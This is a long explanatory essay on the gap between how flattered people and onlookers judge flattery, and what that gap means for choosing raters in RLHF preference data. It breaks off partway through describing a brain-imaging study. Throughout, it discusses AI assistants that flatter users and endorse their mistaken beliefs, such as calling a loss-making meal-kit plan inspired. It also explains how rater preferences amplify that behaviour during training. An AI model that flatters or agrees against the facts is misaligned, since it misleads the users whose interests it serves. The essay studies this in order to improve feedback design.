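# Why human evaluators reward flattery aimed at themselves, and what follows for feedback design

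## Flattery, sycophancy and who gives the ratings

Human ratings partly shape how AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude respond. Companies show people two replies to the same message, ask which is better, and train the assistant to produce more replies like the preferred ones. A well-known side effect is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Psychologists have found that people like a flatterer more when they are the ones being flattered than when they watch someone else being flattered. If that holds for AI systems too, people rating replies to their own messages may reward flattery more than outside raters would.

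Suppose a user wants to leave a salaried job to sell meal kits to students. Each kit would sell for $6, but ingredients and delivery would cost $8. The user shows the plan to an assistant, which generates two replies. In reply A, the assistant calls the plan inspired and says the user has a real feel for what students want. In reply B, it says that every kit would lose $2, so more customers would mean bigger losses.

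The person who picks the better of two replies may be the user, who has just read a compliment to their own work. Or it may be a stranger whom the company pays to compare replies, and who reads the same two knowing that the compliment is for someone else. If users and paid raters tend to pick differently, a company that replaces one group with the other will end up with a different assistant.

### Ingratiation and flattery

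Most of the research on ingratiation began with the psychologist Edward E. Jones's 1964 book *Ingratiation*. Jones used the word for behaviour "designed to increase the attractiveness of the actor to the target" (quoted in Tulips, 1977, *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*). The target is the person the behaviour is aimed at, and an observer is someone else who sees it.

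Jones knew that the definition was too broad, since much of ordinary social life involves trying to be liked. Jones therefore kept the word for attempts that go beyond what people normally expect of each other. Tulips gives the example of a student who tells a tutor that other work left little time for an essay, hoping for more credit than the essay deserves. Motive also matters. Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* gives the example of helping a friend study, which counts as ingratiation if you do it in the hope of borrowing the friend's car, but not otherwise.

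People can ingratiate themselves through praise, agreement or favours, and flattery is the kind of ingratiation that works through praise. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) defines it as compliments and praise, accurate or not, that someone uses to win liking for personal gain. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes it more narrowly as overt and excessive, often with some exaggeration or a convenient omission of faults. The wider definition suits the rating problem better, because a deserved compliment can please a rater as much as an undeserved one, and either can decide a comparison that the arithmetic of the meal kits should have settled.

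Neither definition fits software without adjustment, because both depend on what the flatterer wants. In Jones's account, people decide whether to ingratiate themselves by weighing how much they want the benefit, how likely the attempt is to work and how legitimate it seems. A language model need not weigh anything of the kind. Du and colleagues trace AI sycophancy to training data and to the objectives that developers optimise. Ratings take the place of a motive, because training makes praise more frequent if raters have preferred responses that contain it. Flattery by an assistant therefore means praise of the kind that pleases its target, regardless of intent.

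Du and colleagues also note that people often flatter each other in front of bystanders who can show disapproval, as in meetings and classrooms, while a conversation with an assistant usually has no bystanders. A company that hires a stranger to judge the conversation is in effect adding one.

### Praising the person and agreeing with the position

"Sycophancy" covers a wide range of behaviour in AI research. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours along two lines. One is whether the output concerns the user's position (claims, opinions, values) or the user as a person (abilities, character, feelings). The other is whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. They treat all of it as a pattern in the model's output and assume nothing about intent. Applied to the meal-kit plan, their scheme looks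 like this:

| What the reply concerns | Open form | Subtle form |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable claim | Agreeing that higher sales will cure the $2 loss | Going straight to marketing tips without mentioning the loss |
| An opinion or choice | Endorsing the decision to quit the job | Giving only the reasons in favour of quitting |
| The user's traits or work | Calling the plan inspired and its author gifted | Quietly holding the plan to a lower standard |
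| The user's feelings | Affirming that the excitement is fully justified | Leaving out bad news to keep the mood warm |

The first two rows concern the position and the last two concern the person, though the categories overlap somewhat. Ye and colleagues classify praise of a user's work as praise of the person, but anyone who reads that a loss-making plan is "inspired" will also take it as support for the plan.

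Still, the distinction matters when choosing raters. A stranger cannot enjoy a compliment to the user the way the user can, so using a stranger as the rater removes that pleasure from the comparison. It does much less about agreement. A stranger who shares the user's mistaken belief that selling more can make up for a loss on every sale will like a reply that affirms it, for the same reason the user does.

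AI researchers have mostly studied agreement with the user's positions rather than praise. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with openly giving in to the user on checkable claims and 12 with open praise of the user's traits or work. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) has the same focus in its formal analysis, which counts a reply as sycophantic when it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Findings about this kind of agreement are weak evidence about compliments, and vice versa.

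### How ratings become behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes the usual steps. Developers start with a language model already trained to answer questions. They collect two or more replies to each of many prompts and ask raters to choose the one they prefer. Each record in the resulting preference data typically holds the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply.

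Developers next train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score for a reply instead of more text. They adjust it until chosen replies tend to score higher than rejected ones. In the last stage, the assistant generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. No human needs to read these new replies, because the reward model replaces the raters and applies whatever preferences it has learned from them.

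To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and the formula gives the probability that a rater picks A. That probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

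To train a reward model, developers use the formula in reverse, starting with the known choices and finding the scores that make them most probable. If 60% of raters (an invented figure) prefer the praise in reply A to the criticism in reply B, the best-fitting score for A is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. The calculation doesn't include why raters chose as they did or, in this basic form, who they were. A vote from the person who wrote the meal-kit plan is recorded in the same way as a vote from a stranger. As Lambert points out, "chosen" only means better than the alternative, so the winning reply can still be wrong.

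The effect of a 0.41 lead depends on how hard the last stage of training pushes towards high scores, a relationship that Shapira and colleagues work out. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the push, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the untrained assistant would give the praise and the criticism equally often. With β at 1, the trained assistant gives the praise 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preferences. With β at 5 the figure is 88%, and with β at 10 it is 98%, so users would almost never see the criticism that four in ten raters preferred.

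Real assistants choose among far more than two replies, and Shapira and colleagues derive a general condition for that case. Under a gentle push, sycophancy rises if the starting model's agreeing replies score higher on average than its correcting ones. Under a strong push, the average predicts the outcome less well, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can decide it. The outcome also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it would have praised the meal-kit plan only 1% of the time, the same lead of 0.41 with β at 5 raises that to about 7%.

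All of this traces the problem to the raters, since optimisation can only amplify a bias that is already in the scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise and applies it to biases that come from the state a rater is in when choosing. A rater who has just read a compliment to themselves could plausibly be in such a state.

### Who can be the rater

The addressed user is the person the assistant is replying to. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce such a screen in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and presume that users' choices go into a later reward model. Many products also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which record a verdict on a single reply. The addressed user need not be a customer. In some collection schemes, a paid worker holds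 the conversation and then picks between the replies, so any flattery in them is aimed at that worker. But a worker who invents a business plan for the task probably takes less pride in it than a customer would in a real one.

A third-party rater judges replies addressed to somebody else. This arises easily because writing good prompts and comparing replies are different tasks, and a company may give them to different people.

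A role-playing rater is also an outsider, but is told to judge as if he or she were the addressed user. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), people rated dialogues they had just taken part in. Three outside annotators then read a description of the setting and rated the same dialogues, and were told to answer as though they had been the users. Such instructions direct the rater to consider what the user needs, but it is much less clear whether they also make a compliment to the user feel like a compliment to the rater.

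The remaining option is an automated judge, usually a language model, that compares the two replies. Human preference data is expensive, with contracts that can run from hundreds of thousands of dollars into the millions, and Lambert reports that many newer projects use AI feedback instead. The leading companies don't disclose how they mix the two. An automated judge is not the target of the praise in reply A, but it can still favor that reply if its own training rewarded choices made by users who were being flattered.

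Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called the question of whether the person who wrote the prompt should also give the preference "important and understudied". Schulman thought that having one person do both probably leads to sycophancy, especially when that person is the user. Lambert's textbook treats this as an open research question and describes a practical obstacle to using a separate rater. In a conversation of several turns, someone has to choose a reply before the next message can be written, and it is awkward to bring in another person at every turn.

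### Why a gap between raters would matter

The target-observer gap is how much more favourably targets rate a flatterer than observers of the same behaviour do. The arithmetic above shows why this gap matters for training. Suppose we train two assistants by the same method and on the same replies, one using users' choices and the other using choices strangers make on the users' behalf. Suppose also that 60% of users would choose the praise for their own plan, but only 45% of strangers would choose it for them. The reward model scores the praise 0.41 above the alternative when fitted to the users' choices, and 0.20 below it when fitted to the strangers'. If both assistants start from an even split and β is 5, the first praises the plan 88% of the time and the second 27%.

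Those percentages are made up, and applying the psychology to preference data is an inference that needs testing. Experiments on flattery typically measure how much people like another person, whereas preference data records a choice between two texts. Comparing the texts may itself affect the choice, because a user who sees reply B next to reply A can easily see the $2 loss, while a manager listening to a flattering subordinate usually has no such comparison.

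According to Vonk, onlookers easily spot a subordinate flattering a superior because they can see what the subordinate stands to gain. An AI assistant can't be promoted, so observers may be less suspicious of its compliments than of an ambitious colleague's. If so, the gap between how observers and recipients react to flattery would be narrower for software than for people.

Even if the gap did carry over, it would not all be due to vanity. The user may prefer reply A because they know a supplier has already agreed to halve the cost of ingredients, which the plan didn't mention and the stranger couldn't know.

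## Experiments comparing the person flattered with an onlooker

Psychologists measure the target-observer gap by giving some participants a compliment and having others see or read the same compliment given to somebody else. Everyone then rates the flatterer. If the experimenter assigns these positions at random, a difference between the two groups' ratings must come from the position.

Suppose a business adviser tells a student that her meal-kit plan is inspired, while a second student listens. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first gives the adviser a 6 and the second gives a 5, so the gap is one point. But the first student might like the adviser more simply because the adviser spent time on her plan. To find out, the experimenter needs another pair of students and an adviser who discusses the plan without praising it. If those two give ratings of 5.5 and 4.8, most of the gap was there before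 anyone paid a compliment. With T for the target's rating, O for the observer's, and the labels "praise" and "plain" for the two versions of the adviser, the part of the gap that praise produces is:

$$(T_{\text{praise}} - T_{\text{plain}}) - (O_{\text{praise}} - O_{\text{plain}})$$

In the example, that is 0.5 minus 0.2, or 0.3 of a point.

Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* mentions comparing an actor who ingratiates with one who doesn't, and comparing the person flattered with participants who watch the episode happen to someone else. An experiment with only the first comparison can show that flattery works on its target, but one with only the second can't show that flattery caused any gap it finds between targets and onlookers. A company would have the same problem if its users rated an assistant's replies higher than paid strangers did, because the users might be responding to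 praise or might just be pleased to get an answer to their own question.

### Targets like the flatterer more

Edward Jones, the pioneer of ingratiation research, and his colleagues made an early comparison of targets' and bystanders' judgements in *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (Jones, Stires and colleagues, 1968). In a 2004 review of research on social influence, Cialdini and Goldstein write that a great deal of the work on ingratiation, most of it about flattery, had compared targets' judgements with observers'. Targets tended to view the ingratiator more positively than observers did.

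*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many earlier studies, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. Both effects varied with whether the rater was the target or an observer, how transparent the attempt was and which tactic the ingratiator used. They also varied with the rater's gender, the setting and whether the attempt was aimed at a superior, a subordinate or an equal.

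Some of these circumstances probably overlap. Observers may find the same compliment more transparent than its target does, so "role" and "transparency" may partly measure the same thing. A meta-analysis also compares studies that differ in many ways. If the experiments with observers used cruder flattery than the experiments with targets, observers would look more resistant than they are. Experiments that assign the role at random and hold the flattery constant avoid this problem.

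Gordon's other distinction, between liking and performance, matters for AI feedback. A company that asks which of two replies is better wants a judgement of performance, and Gordon found that ingratiation had only a small effect on those judgements. That is somewhat reassuring, but training can enlarge a small effect. Suppose praise moves raters from an even split to 55% in favour of the flattering reply. In the idealised model of RLHF from the previous section, with β at 5 and a starting model that gives both replies equally often, the trained assistant would flatter 73% of the time. Raters may also not separate liking from performance, since someone who has come to like an assistant may well call its reply the better one.

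In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Vonk investigated the reasons for the gap in a series of experiments with college students. The students generally liked people who complimented them, whether or not they thought the compliments were true, according to *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees* in ISHN, a trade publication for workplace-safety managers. The article quotes Vonk's explanation: "Flattery works because it feels good when you're being flattered". Rogers and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that observers are more likely than recipients to attribute cynical motives to a flatterer.

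Cialdini and Goldstein summarise a traditional explanation for the difference, described by Vonk. The target's self-esteem gains from taking the praise as genuine, while observers have no self-esteem at stake and can think about ulterior motives. Mental load is a rival explanation, since a person in a conversation has less attention to spare than someone watching it. Either could produce the gap that the basic design measures, so further experiments are needed to distinguish them.

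How Vonk's students felt about the people who flattered them did not depend much on whether they believed the flattery. Reminding users to check whether a compliment is accurate may therefore not fix their ratings, because a user could decide that their meal-kit plan isn't inspired and still like the assistant that said it was.

Knowing that a compliment is insincere may not weaken its effect much either. An insincere compliment can still be accurate, as when a salesperson flatters a customer about a coat that really does suit them. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* describes research from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which people who received insincere compliments felt better about themselves and had more positive associations with the store, even when they were aware of the ulterior motive. But Cavazza and Guidetti's *Captatio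 Benevolentiae* reviews other experiments, in which customers who suspected a salesperson's motives were less persuaded by compliments, and the compliments sometimes backfired. So people can be suspicious of compliments aimed at them, at least in a shop, where the salesperson's motive is obvious.

### A politician who praises the audience

Cavazza and Guidetti's own two experiments are among the results that are harder to reconcile with the rule that observers resist flattery. They resemble AI feedback more closely than most experiments do, because participants read a text and then rated its source. The "captatio benevolentiae" of the paper's title is the old rhetorical device of winning an audience's goodwill by praising it. Politicians who use it reach both the people in the hall and everyone who later reads or watches the speech.

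In the first experiment, 63 students at an Italian university read about 250 words from a speech by an invented candidate for student representative. One group read a version in which he spoke in their own department and added a sentence saying he had always valued its students. A second group read the same compliment in a speech to the philosophy department, to which none of them belonged. A control group read the speech with no compliment and no department named. Participants rated the candidate on six adjectives, such as "skilled" and "dishonest", and said whether they would vote for him. Cavazza and Guidetti combined the answers into one score from 1 to 7.

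The average was 5.31 among the students whose department he praised, 4.98 among the observers, who read his praise of the philosophers, and 4.61 in the control group. Only the difference between the first group and the control group was statistically significant.

The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of role. It had 63 people in three groups, or about 21 in each. If the true gap between targets and observers were the 0.33 of a point found in the data, an experiment of this size would detect it at most about one time in four. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 100 people per group. The contrast between roles was also weak. All the participants were students, so a compliment to philosophy students was partly a compliment to people like themselves, and Cavazza and Guidetti acknowledge that some may not have noticed which department the candidate was visiting.

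Cavazza and Guidetti designed the second experiment to deal with these problems. They had 175 university students read a shorter speech by a politician addressing either university students or farmers. In half the speeches, the politician complimented the audience by crediting them with the creativity and intelligence the country needed to escape unemployment. This gave all four combinations that the formula above requires. On the next page, participants had to say whom the politician had been addressing. The researchers excluded the 41 who got it wrong, which left 134.

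| Audience | Rating with the compliment | Rating without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students (participants are targets) | 4.52 | 4.27 | 0.25 |
| Farmers (participants are observers) | 4.34 | 4.02 | 0.32 |

The compliment raised the politician's rating overall (p = .046), and the increase was about the same among observers as among targets (p = .74 for the difference). Participants rated the politician slightly higher when he addressed students, by 0.18 of a point when he paid a compliment and by 0.25 when he didn't. If the experiment had left out the speeches without a compliment, it would have shown a small gap in the expected direction, which researchers might have attributed to flattery.

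Cavazza and Guidetti expected that if observers resisted the compliment, it would be because they suspected the politician's motives, so they asked participants how manipulative and hypocritical the message was. The politician got higher suspicion scores than the student candidate had in the first experiment, but neither the compliment nor the choice of audience raised them.

Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that praise for farmers made students think better of a politician because listeners transfer the attitude a speaker expresses onto the speaker, so someone who says kind things seems kind. In earlier experiments by Cavazza, voters similarly found a candidate more trustworthy, though no more competent, after the candidate complimented a political rival. A paid rater could react to an assistant in the same way. When the assistant calls a stranger's meal-kit plan inspired, the rater may find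 the reply friendly and encouraging and rate it higher for that, without feeling flattered.

This second experiment was still small for comparing targets with observers. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread, assuming four groups of similar size, gives a margin of error of nearly 0.6 of a point around the difference between the two groups' increases. The compliment could therefore have helped the politician half a point more with targets than with observers, nearly twice its average effect, without the experiment detecting the difference. Neither group's increase would be statistically significant alone, so the evidence that observers responded to the compliment depends on pooling their results with the targets'.

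The design also has a gap, because Cavazza and Guidetti recruited no farmers. Participants may have approved of a politician who speaks to young people because they think young people deserve attention, and farmers might have agreed. If both groups had taken part, each would have supplied targets and observers, and any general preference for one audience would have cancelled out.

A compliment to a whole audience also differs from a compliment to one person. Cavazza and Guidetti cite three earlier studies in which people reacted at least as strongly to compliments aimed at their group as to personal ones, provided that the compliment didn't match a stereotype of the group. But students who identified strongly with their category didn't react more strongly in either experiment, although they should have if wounded or gratified group pride were driving the ratings. A compliment to farmers in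 general singles nobody out, so it gives a student observer less reason for envy than hearing a fellow student called brilliant.

### Envy, and the difference a few seconds make

Earlier work suggested that observers who find a compliment genuine don't hold it against the person who gave it. In *Observing flattery* (2013), Chan and Sengupta argued that this is true only of considered opinions. Envy is central to their account. When we hear someone else praised, we compare ourselves with that person before we have thought about whether the speaker is sincere, and the comparison makes us envious.

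Chan and Sengupta tested this in four experiments about a clothing shop, in which a salesperson flatters another customer's dress sense. The compliments of most interest came after the customer had bought something, when the salesperson no longer seemed to need anything. To capture gut reactions, the researchers gave some participants very little time to answer and let others think first. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016), the negative reactions appeared only in the hurried answers. PsyPost's *The price of envy*, a news report on the research, adds that participants with time to deliberate tended to think well of the flatterer.

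The first experiment varied how similar the flattered customer was to the participant. People feel more envy toward those who resemble them, so if envy was the cause, similarity should have made the reaction worse, and it did. Chan and Sengupta then separated two kinds of envy. When the praise seemed sincere, observers felt benign envy, which makes people want to improve themselves. When it seemed insincere, they felt malicious envy, which makes people want to see the other person brought down. Both kinds are frustrating, and frustrated observers disliked both the flatterer and the flattered customer in their immediate reactions.

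In the last experiment, observers chose between two pairs of jeans. Those who had witnessed flattery were more willing to buy the stylish, expensive pair, particularly if some time had passed. HKUST's summary explains this as an attempt to reduce envy by feeling more fashionable. The salesperson benefited from people who had disliked the flattery. People collecting preferences therefore can't always predict a rater's choice from the rater's feelings about a flatterer.

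Workplace research has found reactions similar to envy. *'I disdain the company of flatterers!'* (2024) used a survey of employees at several points in time and two experiments with written scenarios to study how people come to ostracise colleagues they see ingratiating themselves. Like Chan and Sengupta's work, it drew on social comparison theory. In Radboud University's *How the ego inhibits personal development and social attachment*, Vonk looks back on the research and says that people find it extremely irritating to watch someone curry favour with the boss.

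These results suggest that the gap between targets and observers may partly reflect the observers' bias, not only error that flattery introduced among targets. Chan and Sengupta explicitly deny that observers process flattery objectively. If a compliment is sincere and well deserved, an envious observer's rating of the person who gave it is too low. An AI company that relied entirely on observers might therefore train its assistant to withhold praise that users had earned.

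It isn't clear how much envy a paid rater would feel. The user is an anonymous stranger, and a rater who has never wanted to run a business is unlikely to resent praise for a user's meal-kit business plan. A programmer who rates an assistant's replies to other programmers is more like the customers in the shop, because reading that a user's code is elegant may make the rater think of their own code.

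The time a rater takes also matters. In Chan and Sengupta's experiments, observers became more favourable when they had time to think, because they used it to consider whether the salesperson meant the flattery. Giving raters more time could therefore make them more lenient towards flattery, though companies might hope for the opposite. Raters who use the extra minute to check the arithmetic of the meal kits would presumably become less favourable.

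### Onlookers' opinion of those who reward flattery

Rogers and colleagues examined what observers think of a leader who grants a favour to a flatterer, in seven main studies and six supplementary ones with 4,612 participants in total. Observers often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. They also saw such leaders as less competent, felt less committed to them and thought the organisation less fair.

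The results for warmth were more mixed. Granting a favour is generous, and a leader whom the observers didn't yet know could seem warmer for it, but established leaders got no such benefit. In the later studies, Rogers and colleagues varied the type of flattery, who lost out because of the favour, and whether the leader seemed to understand the flatterer's motives. Leaders who showed awareness fared better, but PsyPost's *Flattery can harm leaders' reputations and their organization* reports that granting the favour still made them seem less competent. It also notes the researchers' caveat that they relied on hypothetical scenarios and participants' self-reports.

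Rogers and colleagues didn't compare a target's rating of a flatterer with an observer's, so their results don't measure the gap between the two. They argue that people tend to assume others share their attitudes. An observer who sees through a compliment therefore expects any sensible leader to see through it too, and when the leader rewards the flatterer, the leader seems naive. On this account, observers misjudge how flattery feels to the person flattered.

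If that is right, role-playing raters, who have to judge a reply as if they were the user, face a difficulty. A rater who finds the word "inspired" cloying may assume the user would too and mark the reply down, when the user might have loved it. Whether this is a fault depends on what the company wants from the rater. The rating would be a wrong prediction of the user's choice, but it could be a better judgement than the user's own of what would serve someone about to lose $2 on every sale.

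Observers in these studies also had a personal reason to dislike flattery, since a boss who rewards it has less to give to employees who don't flatter. Rogers and colleagues note that the most obvious victims are the observers themselves. Someone paid to compare an assistant's replies to strangers loses nothing when the assistant flatters one of them. Part of the hostility that researchers have recorded in offices may come from rivalry. If so, that part would be missing from a rating task, much as it seems to have been when Italian students read a politician's kind words about farmers.

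### From rating a person to choosing a reply

The great strength of the basic design is random assignment. In ordinary life, people who receive flattery differ from those who watch it, most obviously in tending to have more power. Assigning the roles by chance removes such differences, so an experimenter can say that being the target caused the higher rating. In real preference data, the roles aren't randomly assigned. Users choose to use an assistant, write their own messages, and differ from paid raters in age, expertise and much else. A company that compared users' choices with those of its paid raters would measure the effect of all these differences along with the effect of being addressed.

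Targets differ from onlookers in more than feeling the compliment, though. They also follow the conversation more closely, and real users may know things about their plans that a stranger doesn't. This difference in knowledge is small in a laboratory, where the compliment concerns an invented task or a whole category of people, so the gap found in an experiment can't be assumed to hold for real users.

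Rating a person is also a different task from choosing between replies. Cavazza and Guidetti came closest to this by having people read a text, but even they asked about the speaker's character rather than the quality of the speech.

Almost a quarter of the participants in Cavazza and Guidetti's second experiment couldn't say, one page later, whom the politician had been addressing. Cavazza and Guidetti could remove them from the analysis. An AI company usually has no such check, and some of its paid raters may read "you have a real feel for this" without noticing that "you" is somebody else. When raters lose track of the addressee, the difference between targets and observers will be smaller than in an experiment that excludes inattentive participants.

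Paid raters also differ from student volunteers in their instructions. A company can give its raters written guidelines, ask them to check facts and compare their answers with one another's. Observers in the flattery experiments only reported an impression. Good instructions might make a paid rater much harder on empty praise than those observers were, though poor ones, such as a request to favour warm, supportive replies, could make the rater more lenient than the user.

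Finally, participants typically met the flatterer once, whereas a paid rater may read the same assistant's replies all day. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that observers would have been more sceptical of the politician in their study had they known that he had already praised other audiences. A rater who has read two hundred replies knows this about the assistant. After seeing it call a meal-kit plan, a wedding speech and a tax spreadsheet "inspired", the rater can tell that the word means little, while the user who asked about the meal kits has seen it only once.

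## Why the person flattered is less suspicious

Psychologists have offered four main explanations for why targets go easier on a flatterer than observers do:

- Self-enhancement: people like to think well of themselves, so the target wants the praise to be true.
- Mental load: the target is busy taking part in the conversation and has little attention left for working out the flatterer's motives.
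- Reciprocity: people tend to like those who seem to like them.
- Plausibility: the praise matches the target's already favourable opinion of themselves, so it looks accurate and the target has no need to look for a motive.

Rogers and colleagues give all of these explanations except mental load in a single passage on why flattery works. Several could be true at once, so to tell them apart, researchers need situations where the explanations predict different reactions.

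### Wanting the praise to be true

If self-enhancement is the cause, compliments should work better on people who need a boost than on people who already feel good about themselves. Targets should also stay more lenient than observers even when they have plenty of time, since time doesn't remove the wish to be admired. Vonk's entry *Ingratiation* adds, following Jones, that neither side has much reason to look closely at what is going on, because the flatterer gets a favour and the target gets to feel good.

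In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Chan and Sengupta found that insincere compliments can still create positive associations with a store. Participants read a department store leaflet that complimented their sense of style. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, they overwhelmingly recognised the flattery as an attempt to sell clothes.

Chan and Sengupta compared first reactions with considered opinions, as they later did with onlookers. In this study, they gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question. According to a summary from HKUST, these participants rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favourably.

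In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later. Chan and Sengupta's explanation is that the later group found their considered opinion harder to recall, so they chose based on their first reaction. First reactions were also better than considered opinions at predicting whether participants said they would shop at the store or join its club.

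A third experiment told participants about the store's drawbacks, such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes. Their considered opinion of the store fell, but their first reaction stayed just as favourable. Similarly, a user who has read in reply B that every kit would lose $2 might change their mind about the plan but still feel warmly towards reply A.

The most direct test of self-enhancement had participants write before they read the leaflet, either about a trait they valued in themselves or about something they would like to change. Writing about the valued trait weakened the leaflet's effect on first reactions and writing about the fault strengthened it, as we would expect if flattery works by satisfying a need to feel good about oneself. But everyone who read the leaflet was its target, so the experiment doesn't show how self-esteem affects the gap between targets and observers.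 Feeling good about oneself might also make an onlooker less envious, which would narrow the gap further.

Other motives can apparently lead people to explain praise away. *When flattery gets you nowhere* (Gagne, Khan and colleagues, 2008) describes people in romantic relationships who discount positive feedback to protect the relationship from an attractive alternative partner.

### Being too busy to ask why

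The mental-load explanation assumes that people judge a flatterer in two steps, which the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* describe. People first form an automatic impression, for example that a salesperson is friendly. They may then correct it by considering other explanations for the salesperson's behaviour. Correcting it takes effort, and a customer who has to listen, reply and compare products may never do so.

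Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, tested this in several experiments on how people judge salespeople. They argued that people use their "persuasion knowledge", which is what they know about the tactics others use to influence them, only once they suspect a motive. They therefore examined how busy people were and how easily an ulterior motive came to mind. When the motive was less obvious, busy targets thought the salesperson more sincere than unbusy observers did. When it was obvious, busy targets used their knowledge of sales tactics just as observers did.

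This fits the mental load explanation well, because spotting an obvious motive takes hardly any effort. It is harder to square with the self-enhancement explanation, since customers presumably want to believe a compliment just as much when the salesperson is plainly after a sale. Self-enhancement could still be right if people can believe what they want to only when the evidence leaves some room for it.

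Whether a motive is obvious to someone depends partly on what they expect and on how often and how recently they have thought of that motive, according to the course notes. A user who read an article about flattering chatbots this morning may therefore question a compliment they would have accepted yesterday.

In Cavazza and Guidetti's first experiment, everyone read a speech, so targets had no more to do than observers. Both groups remembered its content about equally well, scoring 3.35 and 3.41 out of 4. Their suspicion scores, which measured how manipulative and hypocritical they found the speech, were 2.65 for targets and 2.93 for observers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The mental load explanation predicts this result, but so few people took part that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

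Reading an assistant's reply is more like reading that speech than talking to a salesperson, because users can pause and reread before they answer. If mental load explains most of the gap between targets and observers, the gap should be fairly small for AI assistants, except among users who rate in a hurry or are preoccupied with the plan itself.

Two of Chan and Sengupta's results are hard to explain by mental load alone. People who chose a coupon after three days had plenty of time to see through the leaflet, yet they favoured the flattering store more than those who chose at once. In the later experiments on onlookers, those who were hurried disliked the flatterer more than those who were not. If lack of time only prevented people from working out motives, hurry should have made the onlookers more trusting.

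### Liking those who seem to like us

Reciprocity could make targets like a flatterer even if they are as suspicious as any observer. Rogers and colleagues describe two forms of it. People find it hard not to like someone who thinks highly of them, and a compliment can leave them feeling that they owe something in return. The marketing researcher Darren Dahl gives an example of this sense of obligation in Lorraine Chan's *Christmas Clerks Beware* (2006), a university news article. A clerk in a shoe shop fetches pair after pair, and the customer feels guilty about leaving without buying any. A user who feels obliged to an assistant can return the favor without spending money, by pressing the thumbs-up button.

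If reciprocity is why flattered people are less suspicious, friendly attention should lower their suspicion even without praise. A compliment should also lose much of its effect once they learn that everyone gets the same one.

Cavazza and Guidetti think reciprocity best explains their targets' reactions. Reciprocity requires the compliment to make the politician seem better disposed towards his audience, and in their second experiment it did, by 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale. Students also rated him slightly higher when he addressed students, even without a compliment. But Cavazza and Guidetti reached their explanation largely by elimination, after finding that the compliment made students neither more suspicious nor more attentive to the speech. The students' wish to think well of their own group could have produced the same ratings.

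The department store's leaflet is harder to explain this way. It gave every reader the same compliment, so readers had little reason to think the store liked them in particular. Reciprocity also doesn't explain why writing about a valued trait would weaken the leaflet's effect.

### Praise that sounds accurate

Most people consider themselves above average at things like driving, so much praise agrees with what they already think. A user who believes the meal-kit plan is clever will read "inspired" as a correct assessment. An observer who has no opinion of the plan, or a low one, has more reason to wonder what prompted the word. On this explanation, flattery should work best on people who already think well of what is being praised. The self-enhancement explanation predicts the opposite, that flattery works best on people who need reassurance.

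The results of Chan and Sengupta's writing task favour the self-enhancement explanation. Participants who had just described a trait they valued should have found the leaflet's compliments more believable, but they responded less to them. The test isn't conclusive, because someone can be proud of their patience and still doubt their dress sense. Gagne and colleagues' results fit the plausibility explanation better, since people in relationships who had high self-esteem were less inclined to discount positive feedback.

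Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, tried to reconcile the two by hypothesising that people's thoughts about feedback depend on whether it matches their view of themselves, while their feelings depend on how favourable it is. To test this, they gave favourable or unfavourable feedback to people with positive or negative self-concepts. If the hypothesis is right, a user who doubts the plan could think the word "inspired" inaccurate and still enjoy reading it. That would also explain how Vonk's students could disbelieve a compliment and still like the person who gave it. The wording of a rating question would then matter, because asking users which reply is more accurate calls for their thoughts, while asking which they prefer leaves more room for their feelings.

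A brain-imaging experiment offers some support for the idea that accuracy makes praise more rewarding. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023) had students look for a letter T among Ls while lying in a scanner. After each attempt, one of three faces on the screen gave feedback. The sincere face responded to a fast answer with "Excellent! Nice" and to a slow one with "Excellent! But slow". The flattering face gave "Excellent! Nice" at either speed, and the third showed only a row of Xs. The students had learned which face was which in 90 practice trials.

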